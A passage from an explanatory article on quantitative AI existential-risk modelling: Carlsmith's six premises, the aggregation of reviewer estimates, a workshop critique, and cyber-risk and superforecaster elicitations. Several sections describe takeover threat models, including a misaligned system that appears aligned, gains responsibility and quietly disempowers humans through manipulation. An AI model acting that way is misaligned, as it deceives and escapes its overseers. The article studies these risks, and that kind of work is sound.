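Others left blanks, which the model shows as "Null". The article explains that some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The clearest case is Nate Soares, who in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* answered a three-premise version from the appendix of Carlsmith's report. He gave 85% for APS systems becoming feasible, 95% for alignment being much harder than misalignment, and 95% for the deployed systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product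 is 77%, whereas Carlsmith's own numbers give about 5% for this version too.

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, and suspected that he had committed the "multi-stage fallacy", the tendency to underestimate an event's probability by splitting it into many steps. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid answers close to 100%. That caution compounds over six steps, since six answers of 80% multiply to 26%, while six answers of 95% multiply to 74%.

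The six-premise calculation can therefore omit people with strong opinions. It has no result for Soares, who had the highest overall estimate of the twelve, or for the anonymous computer scientist who put the risk below 0.001%, because each left a blank. It also lowers the second-highest estimate, since Daniel Kokotajlo stated an overall risk of 65% but his six answers multiply to 44%.

### How the model turns answers into a distribution

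A user first chooses whose answers to use, which can be one reviewer's, several people's, Carlsmith's or the user's own. By default, the model multiplies each person's six numbers together. The user can turn on an option called "Reviewer's spread" to represent disagreement between reviewers.

The model then treats the reviewers' answers to each premise as a sample from a wider range of possible opinions, and fits a curve to them. The curve is a logit-normal distribution. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds:

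logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of about 2.2, 10% has about −2.2, and 0.5% has about −5.3. A quantity is logit-normal if its logit follows a bell curve. This is convenient here because a bell curve fitted directly to the percentages could produce values below 0% or above 100%, while any logit converts back to a valid probability.

The model centres each curve on the median of the chosen reviewers' answers and matches its width to the variance of their logits. For example, if the median is 50% and the standard deviation of the logits is 2, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 12% and 88%. The fitted curve for timelines was wide enough to be nearly uniform, and the curve for the final premise was close to 100%.

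Next, the model draws one value from each of the six curves and multiplies them, then repeats this many times. The draws are independent, so a high value for timelines does not make a high value for disempowerment more likely. The resulting second-order distribution describes how opinions vary between reviewers, not how unsure each reviewer was of their own answer.

The article reports these results:

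| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| All reviewers, no added spread | "Median among the reviewers" of 9.15% |
| Medians of all reviewers with the reviewers' spread, in a plot of how often the risk exceeds each level | 10% of the distribution above 17%, and 5% above 27% |
| Reviewers' spread, in a cumulative plot for the selected experts | Half of the distribution below 1%, and 10% above 15% |
| Carlsmith's estimates, with equal uncertainty added to all six | Median falls from 5% to about 0.75% |

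In the two plots with the reviewers' spread, the top tenth starts at similar points, 17% and 15%. Random sampling or a slightly different selection of experts could explain the difference. The article's two figures for the middle of expert opinion, 9.15% and 1%, are much harder to reconcile.

### Why 9.15% and 1% are so far apart

Judging by the published answers, the 9.15% is probably the product of the median answers to the six premises, rather than the median of the reviewers' own results. Nine people answered all six questions with definite numbers, and multiplying their median answers gives 9.6%. The small difference probably comes from how blanks were handled or which reviewers were included. Multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median gives 3.5%, or 2.9% without Levinstein, whose review appeared only a month before the model.

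The 1%, by contrast, is the median of many products. Independent draws can make such a median much lower, as an example with two premises and three invented reviewers shows.

| Reviewer | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Jonas | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Petra | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The median of these products is 25%, and multiplying the two median answers also gives 25%. If the answers are instead drawn independently, Maya's 90% for the first premise can be paired with Petra's 10% for the second. The nine equally likely pairs have products of 81%, 45%, 45%, 25%, 9%, 9%, 5%, 5% and 1%. The median falls to 9%, and the chance of a result as high as Maya's falls from one in three to one in nine.

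The real reviewers were less consistent than these three. If they had been as consistent, independent draws could explain most of the gap. The first anonymous reviewer, for example, thought APS systems 90% likely to become feasible but gave high-impact failures only 10%. As a result, keeping each person's answers together lowers the figure from 9.6% to 3.5%, and mixing the nine reviewers' answers lowers the median only a little more, to roughly 3%.

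The rest of the drop to 1% probably comes from the fitted curves and the incomplete reviews. David Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty has a logit of −6.9, far from everybody else's, so it widens the fitted curve in both directions. This changes little on the high side, because no probability can exceed 100%, but it adds many draws close to zero, and one such draw is enough to make the whole product tiny.

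According to the article, the first plot shows that about 5% of experts put the risk above 27%. Three of the twelve reviewers (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares) gave an overall risk of 30% or more. Twelve people are too few to show how common such views are, but the fitted distribution clearly has a smaller share of pessimists than the group it was based on.

Separating a reviewer's answers can also change what they mean. Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment only 20% because he was mostly counting catastrophic disempowerment. He said that if he had included milder kinds, he would have given the final premise a lower probability. His two answers depend on each other, but the model's draws can combine a low value like his for the final premise with someone else's high value for the premise before it.

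### Why more uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean

The last result in the table above comes from an experiment that any user can repeat. With Carlsmith's six estimates and no uncertainty, the risk is about 5%. Widening all six curves by the same amount while keeping their medians fixed steadily lowers the median risk, to about 0.75% at the right-hand edge of the article's plot. This can make it look as if greater uncertainty reduces the danger.

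The median falls because a product is small whenever any one of its factors is small. With six uncertain factors, most draws include at least one low value. In a few draws all six are high, and those results are much larger than 5%. They pull the mean back up without affecting the median.

The article explains this with a standard formula, in which x and y are two uncertain probabilities, E stands for the mean, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

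E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the draws are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is the product of the means. In the example with Maya, Jonas and Petra, both premises have a mean of 50%, so the mean of the nine products is 25%. Someone who was certain that each premise was 50% likely would also get 25%. Uncertainty lowers the median from 25% to 9% but doesn't change the mean.

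In the model, the mean falls slightly because the medians of the curves stay fixed. An estimate of 95% can rise by at most five points but can fall much further, so a wider curve around it has a lower mean. Martin, Chrisman and Englander reported that the mean does not change if the curves' means are fixed instead.

The same formula shows how much assuming independence changes the result. If we multiply each person's own answers first and then average the products for Maya, Jonas and Petra, we get about 36% instead of 25%, and the difference is the covariance. The same happens with the nine real reviewers who gave complete answers. Their own products average 11.2%, but multiplying their average answers to the six premises gives 5.6%, half as much. The article acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero and that the model leaves them out.

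### Froolow's argument and the authors' reply

Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same mathematics in "Dissolving AI Risk". Froolow collected estimates for Carlsmith's premises from people interested in AI risk and sampled from them many times, much as the 2023 model later did. About a third of the resulting distribution lay below a 1% risk, and only 7.6% lay above 35%. Froolow argued that we might well live in a world where the risk is very low, and that a single figure such as 5% hides this possibility.

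Froolow gave a summary figure of about 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one multiplies the odds of all n results, takes the nth root and converts the answer back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%.

A reader objected that people should bet according to the ordinary mean. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and you think the two equally likely. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, so the same bet would seem to lose $11 on average. Froolow replied that neither average was clearly right for this purpose, and that the full distribution mattered more than any summary of it.

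In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander favored the ordinary mean. They called the apparent fall in risk an illusion because the mean hardly changes, and people need the mean to give a single probability of catastrophe or compare the expected results of two policies.

They contrasted this with "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, the paper that inspired Froolow's title. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there ought to be many. The usual calculation also multiplies several uncertain factors. Here, though, uncertainty changes the answer, because the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one depends directly on the low end of the distribution. Even if the mean number is 100, half of the distribution could lie below one, giving us an even chance of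 being alone in the galaxy.

The authors' reply is convincing about the size of the risk, but Froolow's emphasis on the distribution still matters for decisions that depend on learning more. If the risk is either almost zero or very high, research that could tell us which is worth a lot. It would be worth much less if everyone were sure the risk was 5%. The authors accepted something similar when they wrote that meta-uncertainty shows how responsive your beliefs would be to new information.

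### Turning the premises around

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning catastrophe happens only if all its premises are true. Others think survival is the conjunctive outcome. Soares, for example, has listed things that must all go right for humanity to avoid disaster. Adding uncertainty to an argument like Soares's makes catastrophe look more likely.

The two-premise example shows this if the premises are problems that humanity has to solve. With a 50% chance of solving each, the chance of survival is 25% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the answers vary independently between 10%, 50% and 90%, the median chance of survival falls to 9%, so the median risk rises to 91%, but the mean risk is still 75%. With exact probabilities, restating an argument in the negative doesn't change its result.

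This supports the authors' case against relying on the median, since its direction depends on how somebody set up the argument, but it doesn't settle which setup is better. The authors thought that requiring a list of successes might rule out muddling through, which is how people have survived earlier dangers. But they also saw merit in Soares's view that many groups will be building powerful AI, and that a failure by any one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Lifland's review raised the related objection that Carlsmith's focus on avoiding catastrophe, instead of on reaching a safe state, led people to give estimates that were too low.

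The article suggests either building a second model, in which success requires several conditions all to hold, and comparing the two, or reducing Carlsmith's six premises to three. The first two premises would merge into a forecast of when advanced AI arrives, the premise about alignment difficulty would stay, and the last three would merge into the chance of a takeover by misaligned systems. Carlsmith's numbers would then be 52%, 40% and about 25%, which still multiply to 5%. But people might answer three questions differently from six, as Soares did. The 2023 model contains only the six-premise version.

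### The outside view and the weights

The other half of the model covers what forecasters call the outside view, which is based on what usually happens in similar cases. An inside view like Carlsmith's instead works through the steps that would lead to an event. The authors included the outside view partly in case a detailed argument is wrong in some way nobody has noticed.

They discussed five considerations:

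- **A second species:** Humans gained power over other animals through intelligence, so AI that is more intelligent than humans might gain power over us.
- **Past warnings of catastrophe:** Many have been wrong, sometimes because forecasters underestimated how hard people would work to prevent a disaster they had heard about.
- **The most important century:** It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the century that decides humanity's future. On the other hand, economic growth is so fast by historical standards that it can't continue for more than a few thousand years, which may make our period unusual anyway.
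- **The record of futurism:** Long-range forecasts that rest on abstract arguments and get little feedback may not be reliable.
- **Predictions about transformative technology:** People have often expected too much from new technologies, including AI.

For the last two, the paper quotes superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament. One team pointed out that AI has gone through several periods of rapid progress followed by plateaus. These comments give reasons for doubt but no numbers for the model.

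The model groups the outside-view arguments into two approaches, and the user has to supply a credence between 0 and 1 for each, where 0 means the considerations imply no risk and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe. Some considerations appear in the diagram as nodes with no values. Dashed arrows connect them to the inputs to remind the user to think about them, but the program doesn't use them in its calculations. A user could therefore count the last two considerations as separate reasons for doubt, even though they overlap a good deal.

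Users then set three kinds of weights. The first sets the importance of Carlsmith's argument relative to the outside view, which has a fixed weight of 1. The second divides the weight for Carlsmith's argument between the user's own estimates and each reviewer's, and the third divides the outside-view weight between its two approaches. The model shows a result for Carlsmith's argument, a result for the outside view, and a final combined probability.

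For instance, if Carlsmith's argument gives 5% and a user's outside view gives 20%, their weighted average is 8.75% when the argument gets three times the weight of the outside view, and 12.5% when the two are weighted equally.

| Part of the model | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The six premises | Carlsmith, with some changes by the model's authors |
| Estimates for the premises | Carlsmith, the reviewers and the user |
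| Width of the fitted curves | Calculated from the reviewers' answers, or chosen by the user |
| Logit-normal shape and independent draws | The model's authors |
| Outside-view considerations | The model's authors, drawing on published arguments |
| Outside-view credences | The user |
| Weights | The model's authors set defaults, which the user can change |

No expert was asked how much to trust Carlsmith's argument as a whole compared with the outside view, or how strongly an answer about one premise should affect the answer about the next.

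## What a workshop found when it discussed the six premises

Sammy Martin, one of the 2023 model's three authors, held a workshop on it with fellows of PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings people from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory into AI safety. The participants found that several of the six premises were ambiguous, so two people might give a premise different probabilities without disagreeing about AI.

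The surviving record appears to be a comment that Martin posted under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, summarising the points he thought valuable. He didn't say how many people came, how long they talked or whether anyone entered estimates into the model. He also rarely said how many people held a view, so "several discussants" could mean three people or ten.

Nora and Dusan ran the PIBBSS fellowship in the summer of 2023 and accepted 18 fellows, typically late-stage PhD students or postdocs. The timing suggests that Martin's participants came from this group, in which case there were probably no more than 18 of them. The fellows had attended reading groups on AI risk. They were a good group for testing the wording because they knew enough to follow the argument, but most had not spent years using its terms.

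### Which AI systems count

The first premise is about whether APS systems will be feasible, and the participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" in the definition of these systems was too vague. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) requires only superhuman ability on "some set of tasks" that bring power, and doesn't say how many tasks a system must master. A system that is superhuman at engineering but can't persuade people might therefore qualify.

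The participants liked that planning and strategic awareness narrowed the definition. They wanted to narrow it further by listing measurable skills, such as hacking, manipulating an economy or spreading propaganda. A list would have made the question clearer, but they disagreed about which skills mattered most.

They also thought the risk depended on which abilities came first. If AI systems understood their strategic position before they could plan well, they might manipulate people only about as skilfully as humans do. People could catch some of these attempts and treat them as a warning. If advanced capabilities came first, a system might design and release a bioweapon without understanding much about the world or its own place in it. Such a system would lack two of the three APS properties, so the model would leave that disaster out.

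A user who wants a number for the first premise will probably look for a published forecast. Most of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI, and the workshop compared what those two terms require with what the premise's own term requires.

| Term | What qualifies a system |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Its effect on the world, which could be very rapid economic growth or great destruction |
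| AGI | Its results on tests, such as holding up under expert questioning designed to expose it as a machine |
| APS system | Long-term planning, and human-like ability on the tasks that matter for a takeover |

Some definitions of AGI require much less than the definition of APS does. For example, an AI system might match people on everything that takes under a minute of thought and still be unable to plan anything that takes a month. Researchers also disagree about the order in which APS systems, AGI and transformative AI will arrive. According to Martin, Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI first and transformative AI last, with APS systems arriving in between or at the same time as transformative AI.

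To convert an AGI forecast, a user needs two more judgments:

P(APS) = P(AGI) × P(APS if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(APS if no AGI)

Suppose a published forecast gives AGI an 80% chance by 2070 (the numbers here are invented). If the user thinks APS systems are 60% likely in a world with AGI and 20% likely in a world without it, the probability for the first premise is 52%. The participants thought the two extra numbers were hard to find because people understand APS systems less well than AGI and forecast them less reliably. They also worried about anchoring, since someone who starts from the published 80% and takes a little off for the difference in definitions may never get as low as 52%.

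Forecasts of transformative AI cause a different problem. AI can transform the economy only if people have built and used it, so these forecasts already account for some of the incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. A user who enters such a forecast for the first premise and then multiplies by 80% for incentives may be counting the same doubt twice.

One commenter disagreed with the workshop's preference for AGI as the better understood term. The commenter thought that AGI was poorly defined, and that AI would never exactly match the full range of human abilities but could be dangerous without doing so. A future system that lost some human-like skills irrelevant to taking power would be further from AGI but no safer. The commenter considered GPT-4 general, in the sense of not being narrow, but not an existential threat. The commenter also found APS too vague, particularly because people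 interpreted the six premises so differently, but still thought it was the more constructive term for thinking about this risk.

Martin replied that he had meant AGI as public forecasts define it. One method he had in mind estimates when an AI system could predict, with negligible error, what a human expert would write over a given length of time. He agreed that getting from such a system to a takeover required many more assumptions. The two positions are compatible. AGI is easier to forecast because it can be tied to tests. But APS is closer to what makes AI dangerous, and the model requires a number for APS.

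### What "alignment is hard" leaves open

Carlsmith's third premise, on alignment difficulty, is only that aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Someone can accept this without knowing how many of the systems people build will be misaligned. It could be all of them, or a single one built by a careless company.

The participants settled on a reading in which at least one APS system is misaligned somewhere, and any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Martin thought this was the best way to make the whole argument logically valid. But this reading also allows for aligned APS systems, since the leading projects might be careful and succeed at alignment while reckless competitors fail.

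That makes the next premise, on high-impact failures, much harder to answer. An expert has to estimate the chance of great damage in each of several worlds and weight it by how likely that world is:

- People have already deployed aligned APS systems and use them for defence.
- Earlier, smaller incidents have led to a strong response, even without help from aligned APS systems.
- A misaligned system appears without warning and improves too quickly for anyone to respond.
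- AI improves slowly, but every system is misaligned, and control slips away through widespread failures of automation.

An expert has to estimate the premise on disempowerment in the same way. If these four worlds were the only possibilities, the two premises together would require eleven probabilities: three for the worlds (the fourth follows, since they add up to 100%), four for high-impact failures and four for disempowerment. The expert enters only two numbers in the model, so they have to account for these eleven in their head.

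Several participants proposed splitting the premise on alignment difficulty into two questions: how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems, and how hard it is to build aligned ones. If alignment is easy but a few developers don't bother with it, for example, misaligned systems are likely, but so are aligned ones that could help contain them. The split would capture that situation, which a single number hides. It would not show whether developers can recognise a misaligned system before they release it. The participants also thought the model was unclear about how detection would affect deployment.

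Martin suggested something similar in an exchange with a reader, Joe Brenton. Brenton had pointed out that the model might settle a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether the economist Tyler Cowen would agree that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. Martin thought the model plausibly qualified, but he thought the later premises needed a risk assessment with experts, much as one would use wargames and expert opinion to judge the chance of a war over Taiwan. He suggested that it might help to spell out scenarios for each step, such as damage through autonomous weapons or economic disruption. Another commenter doubted that this would satisfy Cowen, since economists distinguish a model of what drives people's behaviour from a survey of what experts believe.

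### How two readings change the answers

This example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when experts interpret the premise on alignment difficulty differently. Ines and Viktor both accept that APS systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. They also agree on everything in this table.

| World | Chance of this world | Chance of high-impact failures in it |
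|---|---|---|
| Every APS system is misaligned | 20% | 90% |
| Some are misaligned, others aligned | 40% | 0% |
| Every APS system is aligned | 40% | 0% |

The zero in the middle row means that both expect aligned systems to stop misaligned ones before they do great damage.

Ines takes "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one system is misaligned, so she answers 60%. In a third of those cases every system is misaligned, so her answer for high-impact failures is a third of 90%, or 30%. Viktor takes the premise to mean that every system is misaligned, so he answers 20% for alignment difficulty and 90% for high-impact failures.

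| | Ines | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 20% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 90% |
| Product | 18% | 18% |

They appear to disagree sharply about both premises, but the products of their probabilities are identical. This holds as long as high-impact failures happen only in worlds where both readings of the premise are true.

Mixing their answers gives the wrong result. Ines's 60% multiplied by Viktor's 90% gives 54%, three times the 18% that each of them believes. Viktor's 20% multiplied by Ines's 30% gives 6%. Averaging their answers to each premise before multiplying gives 40% × 60%, or 24%, which is also wrong.

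The 2023 model would give 18% for both by default, but its "Reviewer's spread" option can pair an answer like Ines's with one like Viktor's. The real reviewers' numbers don't show how much of their disagreement about alignment difficulty comes from different readings.

Keeping the answers together isn't always enough. Suppose Ines and Viktor both become less confident in aligned systems and raise the chance of high-impact failures in the mixed world from zero to 30%. Ines's answer for the premise on high-impact failures rises to 50%, and her product to 30%. Viktor's answers don't change, because he reads the premise on alignment difficulty as false in the mixed world. His product stays at 18%, although he now agrees with Ines that the overall chance of high-impact failures is 30%. The other 12 percentage points come from failures in the mixed world, which his reading excludes.

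An interviewer could find this out by asking each of them to describe a world in which alignment is hard. The team had this sort of check in mind when it tested card sorting before asking for probabilities.

### A trillion dollars of damage

Participants compared Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact failures, $1 trillion of damage, with several ways that AI might take over. The threshold fits a series of destructive attacks, but not a scenario in which an AI system seems aligned, receives more and more responsibility and acquires its resources legally. It also fits poorly with a silent coup carried out mostly through manipulation and economic pressure. In those cases, people might lose control before anyone could identify a trillion dollars of damage.

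How much this matters depends on how literally someone takes the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert who has accepted the first three premises sees a 20% chance of open attacks that pass the threshold and a separate 5% chance of a quiet takeover that does little damage beforehand. The expert thinks half of the open attacks would end in human disempowerment, so the total chance of disempowerment is 15%. If the expert takes the threshold literally, the answers are 20% and 50%, which multiply to 10% because they leave out the quiet takeover. To get 15%, the expert has to count a quiet takeover as a high-impact failure and answer 25% and 60%.

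Carlsmith wrote "say" before the trillion-dollar figure, so the looser reading seems fair. But an expert who sees only a short question and a slider could easily take the figure as a strict limit.

In another comment, Martin described the model's version of this premise as misaligned systems being "capable of causing a large global catastrophe upon deployment". A system could be capable of that and never do it, so this wording allows for a quiet takeover. But the next premise is about whether humans respond to the catastrophe well enough, and in a quiet takeover there may be nothing obvious to respond to.

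Some participants also asked whether money spent on mitigation or defence should count towards the $1 trillion threshold. If misaligned systems did $300 billion of damage and governments and companies spent $800 billion protecting themselves, the total would pass the threshold only if defence counted. This matters most if people respond well, because effective defence would raise spending and reduce the damage.

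The participants also mentioned disasters that no version of the threshold would cover. Rapid technological or social change might lead to an existential catastrophe without any AI system seeking power. Carlsmith had said that he was examining only one kind of worry about AI, so leaving these disasters out is not an error in his argument, but it does mean that the model's result is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

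### How much to trust the six premises

The workshop participants spent less time on the outside view, but they recommended giving it more weight than the model's default. They suggested weighting it equally with the estimates from the six premises.

Their reasons mostly pointed towards a lower risk. Few people outside the field had closely examined the arguments, especially those about alignment difficulty. Investors did not seem to expect transformative AI soon. If they expected to be much richer in a few years, or dead, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should be higher. The participants also brought up the Fermi paradox. An AI system that had replaced its makers might well survive and spread through space, so the absence of visible aliens fits better with catastrophes that leave nothing behind.

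They thought the six-premise structure itself was biased towards optimism. But Martin reported that they wanted to balance it with the reverse structure, in which survival requires several conditions to all hold, rather than replace it.

Equal weighting can raise or lower the combined risk, depending on the user's outside view. It raised the risk in the earlier example, where the outside view was 20% and Carlsmith's argument gave 5%. If the user's outside view is instead 1%, for reasons like the participants', moving from a three-to-one weighting in favour of the six premises to an equal one lowers the combined risk from 4% to 3%.

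## Later projects that asked for judgments node by node

MTAIR never put its map's questions to outside experts, so the project provides no evidence of whether experts could have answered them. Others have since tried parts of the plan. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked cybersecurity experts about one factor at a time. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's six premises. A master's student used a language model, rather than interviews, to build the network from written arguments.

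### A model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each model, the yearly damage is a product of four quantities:

damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The team split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. It first used sources such as police data and security companies' reports to estimate every value for a world without useful AI, and had an expert review each of the nine models. Experts then judged how AI would change the values.

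The team tied each question to a benchmark to avoid asking about "advanced AI" in general. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. A typical question was, roughly, how likely a criminal gang would be to get into the company's network if the gang had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

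Manheim had rejected Bayesian networks partly because their tables grow quickly. SaferAI's team used one anyway but kept the tables small. An attack fails if any step fails, so experts only have to judge each step for the case in which the previous step succeeded. Each factor also depends on only one benchmark. With five tasks per benchmark, each factor needs five estimates, instead of the 25 it would need if it depended on both benchmarks. However, the network can't be used to calculate, for instance, how likely one step was to succeed given that another did, so it lacks a main advantage of Bayesian networks over Analytica.

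### What the human experts did

The team questioned human experts about only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company by an established criminal gang. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This response rate, about one in five, was similar to that of the 272-expert Delphi study.

The scenario had ten factors: the number of gangs, the number of attacks per gang, six steps of the attack, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. At five tasks per factor, each expert made 50 estimates. For each one they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, their confidence that the truth lay between the two, and their reasons. That comes to 200 numbers. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts gave all their estimates again. The whole exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. (An earlier trial,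 described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had covered a single factor.)

The experts could make these judgments, but they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the probabilities of the steps. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder. Murray and colleagues thought this partly reflected real doubt about what such an AI system could do outside a test, but pointed out that quantities also have more room to vary, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

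The experts' reasons explain some of the spread in their estimates. Some argued that technical skill wasn't the main barrier to an increase in the number of gangs, since a newcomer also has to be accepted by an established ransomware group. One group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old code. Experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at getting a victim to pay. Many felt they could learn little about that step from the benchmark.

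Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. They calculated a correlation for each expert, which would be 1 if the ranges widened exactly in step with the distance from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They measure consistency rather than accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

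To combine the answers, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. It never pairs one person's high value with another's low one, which was the problem with the "Reviewer's spread" option in MTAIR's 2023 model. But it treats the factors as independent, which the team called a limiting assumption.

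### Language models as stand-in experts

Nine scenarios at $10,000 each would have cost more than MTAIR's $80,000 grant. For the other eight, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a defensive security specialist with ten years' experience. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The team could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Such differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so two factors that are each 70% lower cut the total to about an eleventh. In at least one case, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

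The invented experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did, which may only mean that five personas of one model aren't very different. In some cases they expected a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that this system could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 made the risk lower than it would be without AI. The model's stated reasons included friction from using unreliable tools, but the team traced part of the drop to the model's tendency to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, even one, which lowers the mean.

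*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, lists four tests the team ran on the stand-ins: whether the model could distinguish hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, whether its estimates rose with task difficulty, whether they moved in the right direction when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger, and how they compared with those of human groups. A model could pass all four and still be badly wrong about how often gangs will attack. Human experts' estimates are the only standard available for that, and nobody has yet checked them against events either.

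Interest in simulated experts is likely to continue because suitable people will remain scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says they are worth considering because human experts are expensive and scarce, and few know both AI and the risk in question. It recommends using simulated experts in a structured process such as a Delphi study. In the cyber project, however, a second round of estimates made little difference to the model's answers.

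### Whether narrower questions help

When Jakub Kryś and colleagues presented the project online, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked why they did not instead describe a new AI system to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He expected this to give better estimates, especially when experts knew more about the system than its benchmark scores.

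The team replied that its experts had found narrower questions easier to reason about and easier to reach a consensus on. It also cited a standard elicitation textbook, which cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting questions up, but conceded that the studies were old and might not apply to a model like this one.

Roger was not persuaded by the point about consensus. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the two. Using the organisers' model hides that disagreement instead of resolving it. Experts already interpreted narrow questions differently, and the team worried that they would also silently imagine different scenarios when answering the direct question.

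These arguments concern both whether each answer is better and whether the total is still accurate after the answers have gone through the model. An approach can do well on one and badly on the other. The team accepted that it didn't know whether the improvements in individual answers carried through to the total.

Each answer can be correct for the situation the expert had in mind while the total is wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly damage is $500 million. Experts judge that a new AI system would double both the number of attacks per gang and the chance of success, which raises the damage to $2 billion. If they are right about this but the higher profits attract another 100 gangs, the damage is $4 billion. If companies instead improve their security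 in response and the chance of success falls back to a tenth, the original 100 gangs do $1 billion of damage. The $2 billion estimate is half the actual damage in the first case and twice the actual damage in the second.

Roger raised these two effects and thought that leaving out considerations this large was a more serious problem than imprecise estimates. The team agreed that the effects were real. The team could add links between the factors, but the experts would then have to estimate how strong the links were, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

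Small errors also compound when many factors are multiplied. Without AI, the six steps of the ransomware attack had probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%, which multiply to about 3%. If an expert overestimated each by ten percentage points, the product would be about 9%. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the others.

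The team had a good reason for the detailed model that doesn't depend on accuracy. The model shows which factors account for the increase in risk, so a company could see which step of an attack to defend. A single estimate of total damage can't show that, though one could ask the same experts for both. The best test of who is right would be to compare both sets of answers with later incident data, but no such test exists yet.

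### Superforecasters and the six premises

Good Judgment's exercise asked the same people about both the parts and the whole. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract, almost three times MTAIR's grant, to pay for the exercise and for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report in September 2022. They worked separately and filled in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. They could then discuss the questions as a team on a forecasting platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their answers until May 2023. The table shows percentages, and the ranges leave out answers that weren't a single number.

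| Premise | Range, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 5 to 91.5 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 20 to 100 | 85 | 90 |
| Alignment difficulty | 5 to 100 | 50 | 58 |
| High-impact failures | 0.001 to 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | about 0 to 70 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 to 100 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Overall risk | about 0 to 15 | 0.3 | 1 |

By 2023 the group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Readers could not have learned this from the overall figure of 1%. Most of the superforecasters expected powerful systems that are hard to align, but doubted that such systems would do great damage and, above all, that humans would then fail to stop them.

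The exercise is less informative about whether multiplying the six answers gives a good estimate of the overall risk. Of the 18 people who gave numbers for everything in 2022, 13 stated an overall risk that roughly matches the product of their answers, so they may just have multiplied. Two others stated a risk far above the product of their answers. One stated 15% when the product was 0.4%, and the other stated 5% when it was 0.007%. These two may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, or have misunderstood one of the questions. Carlsmith had warned in his report of the bias that Soares called the multi-stage fallacy, and the form asked the superforecasters about it directly.

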